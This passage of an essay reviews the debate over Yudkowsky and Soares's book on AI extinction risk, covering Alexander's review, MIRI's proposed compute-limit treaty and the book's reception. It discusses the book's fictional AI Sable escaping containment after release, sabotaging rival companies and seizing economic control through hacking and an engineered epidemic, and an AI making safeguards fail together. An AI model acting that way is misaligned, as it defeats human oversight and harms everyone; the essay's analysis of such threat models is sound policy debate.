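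Yudkowsky replied with an illustration in which two dozen things change between the time when mistakes are survivable and the time when they are not. Twelve show up early and careful researchers discover another six, but the last six surprise everyone. Two thirds of the existing safeguards survive those surprises, but the rest fail and humanity dies. Another participant objected that the outcome depends on how the safeguards combine. If three safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of continuing to work, the chance of survival is about 30 percent when safety requires all three and about 96 percent when any one is enough. The second figure is probably too high, because an AI trying to defeat the safeguards could make them fail together, but Yudkowsky's conclusion still requires more than the existence of some surprises.

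Moderates can hold these views without being complacent. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, rejected the suggestion in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he expects everything to be fine as long as AI's trend lines don't change.

### Competition in 2026

According to the website's *Part II* index, the story has only one AI as smart as Sable partly for the sake of realism. So far, competition has looked more like Alexander's picture. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that people widely considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding tools, but OpenAI narrowed it within a couple of months.

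In the story, at least five months pass before Sable starts sabotaging its competitors, and none of them catches up. With companies this close together, at least one probably would have. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are both released models, so comparing them doesn't show how far ahead a company's unreleased work might be. Even a short lead could be enough for an AI that needs only a night to become dangerous.

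### Hacking, factories and "lol"

Alexander's other objection is that the story is a response to an argument that sceptics have already lost. Around 2005, sceptics said that nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet or a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares developed elaborate replies about how an AI could get such access anyway. Alexander thinks the only reasonable reply now is "lol", because companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet and investors will compete to build them automated factories.

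He first makes this complaint about the last chapter of the book's opening part, then applies it to Sable. To him, the hacking and the epidemic seem meant to make Sable "earn" control of the economy, in a literary sense, when people would probably just hand it over. Each extra twist also gives readers another chance to decide the whole story sounds crazy.

The authors deliberately made the AI's takeover difficult by depicting the company, Galvanic, as fairly careful. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that readers might otherwise blame the disaster on a cynical portrait of a careless company. They expect the most reckless real companies to take significantly fewer precautions, and think one such company is enough to cause a disaster. The defender on Less Wrong similarly said that things go wrong at an earlier stage in *AI 2027*, where people give power away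 before an AI has to take it.

This reasoning is sound, since an AI that could defeat a careful company could also defeat a careless one. But it only persuades readers who believe the harder story. Someone who doubts that an AI could arrange a pandemic may readily believe that a business would let an AI run its accounts.

In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz treats this kind of access as a question of degree. He asks at what point a user should worry about giving OpenAI's Astra model credentials it could use to do serious damage. He would take extra precautions before using it for high-stakes tasks, but is happy to let it do ordinary work as an agent.

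The story partly supports Alexander's view. Galvanic keeps Sable off the internet during its sixteen-hour test, which is the precaution that sceptics counted on in 2005. Sable gets out days later, when the company releases it to paying customers.

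## The proposed ban and whether the book could win the public

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that a careful company can prevent an outcome like Sable's, so in the last part of the book they ask governments to stop the work altogether. Alexander lists what they propose:

- The leading countries sign a treaty that bans further AI progress.
- Anyone who gathers a large number of GPUs submits to inspections, to show that they aren't training AI models on them. People without a licence may own only a few.
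- Governments also ban research into more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise let people train powerful AIs on less and less hardware.
- The treaty's members stop other states from building AI, with military strikes if necessary.
- They carry out those strikes even if the other state threatens to respond with nuclear weapons.
- The ban lasts for decades, not for ever. The authors tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people can work on alignment.

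Alexander thinks the proposed ban is roughly as strong a response as the authors' assumptions call for, and describes it as "more-or-less lifted from the playbook for dealing with nuclear weapons". He is more curious about how anyone would get the major countries to agree, a step he thinks the authors pass over.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* is much more hostile. Its reviewer thinks the strikes "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", and doubts that the superpowers would trust each other to keep their commitments. How much nuclear risk is worth accepting depends on the danger it averts. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept a lot, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The answer is much less clear if the chance of that is under 25 percent, as Alexander estimates.

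### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI later published a draft agreement that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the limit. Countries would move their AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could check what they were doing. No unmonitored site could have more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

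The proposed limits are strict. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training usually uses perhaps half of that capacity, so 16 of them would perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, they would need two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold, four years to reach the ban threshold, and nearly 2,000 years to match the largest existing training run. One critic used the last figure to argue that the limit is too low, since existing models haven't caused a catastrophe.

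The limit has to be low partly because algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25. The book therefore proposes banning some research too, which is harder to police than hardware. Commenters on Alexander's review pointed out that the reasoning models of early 2025 came mostly from cheap further training of existing models, and that companies keep many of their improvements secret. Others replied that a better algorithm is little use without a large cluster to run it on, and that a company hiding one would be running a criminal conspiracy, which employees tend to expose. MIRI's researchers believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist.

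### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Countries began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1968. The five that openly had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament, but they have not disarmed. The rest agreed not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. International inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, supplier countries restrict exports, and the great powers put pressure on governments that try to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2025 there were nine.

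A sceptical reader of Alexander's review argued that this is a fair success for nuclear weapons, but that by the book's thesis even one superintelligence is too many. The reader also gave five reasons why an AI treaty would be harder to get.

The great powers already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, so it mostly stopped other countries from catching up. An AI treaty would require the United States and China to give up something their own companies are building. Defenders answer that the leaders of both countries want to live and would gain nothing by being the first to build a machine that kills them. This argument works if the leaders are convinced the machine would kill them, but leaders who put that risk at 10 percent and the risk of losing the race at 50 percent might well keep going.

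The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because they limited the great powers themselves. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI proposal, compares closing a data centre to decommissioning warheads under the START treaties. Each side would want to verify that the other had done it, and neither would have to take the other's word. This is a reasonable reply to The Spectator's remark about trust.

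But those treaties left both sides with large arsenals, and zero is harder to enforce than a high limit. If two countries agree to keep 1,000 warheads each, one that secretly builds 800 more gains little, but if they agree to keep none, one that secretly builds 800 may be able to dictate terms to the world. A government that secretly continued AI research after everyone else had stopped could gain the same power, if it could control what it built. The government most likely to cheat may therefore be one that wrongly believes it has solved alignment.

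Another difference is that nobody gets rich by building a nuclear weapon, whereas many people expect to get very rich from AI. The sceptic compares AI to drugs, which people smuggle even into prisons. One answer is that people would have to use an illegal AI in secret, which would make it much less profitable. That is a better answer to smuggling than to lobbying, because lobbyists can legally oppose the treaty before it exists.

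There is also no obvious place to draw the line. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a country could build one by accident while working on something else, which doesn't happen with atomic bombs. Computing power also gets cheaper every year. Defenders of the ban are not very worried, since lawmakers can pick an arbitrary number and set it low, much as they do with speed limits. They concede that the number would have to keep falling and that the ban would only delay superintelligence.

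The last difficulty is inspection. To be sure that the United States wasn't training models, China would want to look inside American data centres, including the one in Utah where the National Security Agency keeps its intelligence. Even nuclear inspections have failed. Inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s because they were too deferential, and in the 1990s their demands were so intrusive that Saddam Hussein refused to comply, although he had no active programme. Cryptographic methods might one day show that a chip isn't training a model without revealing what it is doing, but they haven't been developed yet. Giant data centres use so much electricity that they are easier to find than hidden centrifuges, but a single rack of servers is harder to find than either. Inspection could probably work for as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips.

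Alexander's nuclear comparison is most accurate about the methods, which are inspections, export controls and the threat of force. It gives less reason to expect countries to agree to them, because the nuclear powers never had to give up their own weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares need governments to fear AI more than they ever feared nuclear weapons, and they wrote the book to try to create that fear.

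### Yudkowsky's record as a persuader

Alexander takes that attempt seriously mainly because of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. About fifteen years before the review, Yudkowsky decided he could help AI safety by writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Yudkowsky was then almost the only person working full-time on the problem, and many people, including Alexander, gently suggested he had better things to do. Alexander now says they could hardly have been more wrong.

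The story found hundreds of thousands of readers, and The Atlantic, Vice and Syfy praised it. Alexander still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who work on AI safety and say in public that an adviser got them into the field, then admit in private that it was the fan fiction. He estimates that, at the salaries AI companies now pay, Yudkowsky got "a few billion dollars in free labor" from it. Even so, he turned down a request for a grant to distribute copies to students in Bangalore. He hates it when people get angry at him, and an earlier project of that kind had made people angry about spending charity money on fan fiction.

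The anecdote is a good reason not to be confident that the book will fail, and Alexander doesn't claim much more for it than that. The story succeeded by attracting a small number of very able people, and a few hundred of those can transform a small field. A treaty would need the support of senators, generals and a large part of the public in several countries. The story also had years to attract them, and MIRI doesn't think the world has that long now. And people could read the story just for entertainment, whereas the book asks its readers to demand that their governments shut down a large industry.

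### Whether a doubter should recommend it

Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary people even though he doubts its central claim, and Mowshowitz does the same. Collier thinks this is a mistake. She says people who worry about AI are naturally tempted to embrace anything that makes the public worry too, but that "details matter". She says more mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's position means giving up valuable work for policies that nobody can implement and that would wreck the world economy. If the book convinces readers that only a total ban can help, they may see no point in a law that requires companies to report their safety tests.

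In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms agrees that details matter and says he has enjoyed debates over everything from scaling laws to the speed of neurons. But he thinks Collier picked the wrong details. She treats a runaway burst of self-improvement as essential to the argument, and he says it isn't central to MIRI's case. He adds that having several AIs of similar power would make the situation more dangerous, because developers racing each other have less time for safety. Moderates like Alexander usually find a world of many AIs somewhat reassuring, so Harms is disagreeing about the risk itself as well as about Collier's reading.

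Collier's objection is strongest against people who recommend the book without mentioning their doubts. Alexander explained his doubts at length in the same post that recommended it. But if a reader buys the book on his advice and gives it to a friend, the friend gets the book without those doubts.

The writer Aella complained that the critics were like scientists who are warned about an approaching asteroid and object that it is 20 percent slower than the author says. Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that she is biased. The comparison also assumes that everyone agrees the asteroid will hit, which is the main thing Collier and Alexander doubt.

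Another reviewer, who writes as Nomads Vagabonds, accepted the book's account of the danger but not its demands. The reviewer argued that people who really expect an apocalypse should ask for things that politicians might grant, because even a 1 percent reduction in the risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replied that this is a maths problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that moderate laws have a 50 percent chance of passing and a treaty has a 2 percent chance. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent might think that the laws would lower it by one percentage point and the treaty by 75. Allowing for the chance of passing, campaigning for the laws would then lower the risk by an average of half a point, and campaigning for the treaty by 1.5. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might think that the laws would lower it by five points and the treaty by 15, which makes the averages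 2.5 and 0.3. Given their beliefs, the first person is right to campaign for the treaty and the second for the laws.

The calculation leaves out any effect that one campaign has on the other. Mowshowitz thinks a demand outside the normal range of politics can make smaller demands easier to grant. He also says such demands have sometimes won outright, citing the abolition of slavery as a good example and communism and fascism as bad ones. People remember these cases because the campaigners won, so they are weak evidence of how often such demands succeed.

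### How the book was received

In its first weeks, the book reached eighth place among non-fiction titles on Apple Books, and second in the United Kingdom. Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, introduces it as a New York Times bestseller. Alexander had been a little surprised by its endorsers, who included the actor Stephen Fry, the economist Ben Bernanke and a former undersecretary of Homeland Security. The book has thus reached well beyond MIRI's usual audience. But a bestseller list measures sales over a week or so, and supporters had organised pre-orders to boost sales.

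Reviewers disagreed about whether the book is a good read. Alexander says that it "respects its readers' time and intelligence", while Transformer's reviewer thought it should be a wake-up call but regretted that it was "such a chore to read". Kelsey Piper, who reviewed it for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found the first half weak and the second stronger. The journalist Timothy Lee, who rejects the book's main arguments, liked the first few chapters best. John Pressman, a critic of the authors, objected to the parables on principle, writing that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Shlegeris admired the first two parts but would tell people to skip the third, which contains the treaty. Professional readers and specialists agree so little that their reviews are a poor guide to how the book affects people who have never thought about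 AI.

Piper also argued that the only question that matters about a book like this is whether it is right. In his links post for October 2025, Alexander went through the reviews and found something useful in all of them, friendly or hostile, except the one in The New York Times, which he called "remarkably bad". That review said the book never defines superintelligence, but the definition is on page 4.

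Evidence that the book changed minds is harder to find. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from someone outside the rationalist community who picked up the book because of Alexander's review. But this reader already followed Alexander's blog and had once followed Mowshowitz's, so the example is mostly evidence that Alexander can get his own readers to pick up a book.

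When MIRI told donors about the book, it discussed its own ability to do unfamiliar work, not the book's effect on the public. In a discussion after publication, one person on MIRI's side agreed with a critic that *AI 2027* had so far had more visible impact. That person was more hopeful than the critic about the book's future influence, and was still watching its sales, readership and use in universities. If they are right about the impact so far, *AI 2027*, the "boring story" that Alexander helped to write, has done better than the book's blunt one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since *AI 2027* is free to read online and came out five months earlier.

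### Public opinion and the argument since

Americans are now uneasy about AI. The polling centre AP-NORC titled its October 2026 report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. MIRI's theory was that the public might be ready for a blunt warning, and it would have hoped to see a majority like this.

The poll can't show that the book influenced public opinion. Even if a million Americans had read it, an enormous sale for such a book, they would be less than half a percent of the country's adults. Those who bought it were probably already more worried than average. In the year between the book and the poll, people also had many other reasons to form an opinion, including their own use of AI and any effect it had on their jobs. A survey of the same people before and after they read the book would be better evidence. People can also think that AI is moving too fast without supporting a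 treaty that governments would enforce with air strikes. Many of them might be content with the slower progress and stronger safety rules that Alexander favours.

The two camps are still arguing about candour and strategy, and in 2026 Alexander discussed the subject with Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications. Yudkowsky has meanwhile restated the case for a ban in a way that requires less agreement from the people he wants to persuade. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that most people who now worry about AI came to the issue late and haven't grasped all the reasons for concern, but that what they already accept is enough to justify a law. He wants the limit "drawn sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before something goes badly wrong.

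A person can accept that argument without believing that everyone will almost certainly die. Mowshowitz made the same point about Nostream, the commentator who put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He wrote that if he held Nostream's beliefs, he would favour holding off on superintelligence for some time, if anyone could find a way to do so. Alexander's estimate is similar to Nostream's, and he too would like a long delay. He mainly doubts that a treaty could achieve one.
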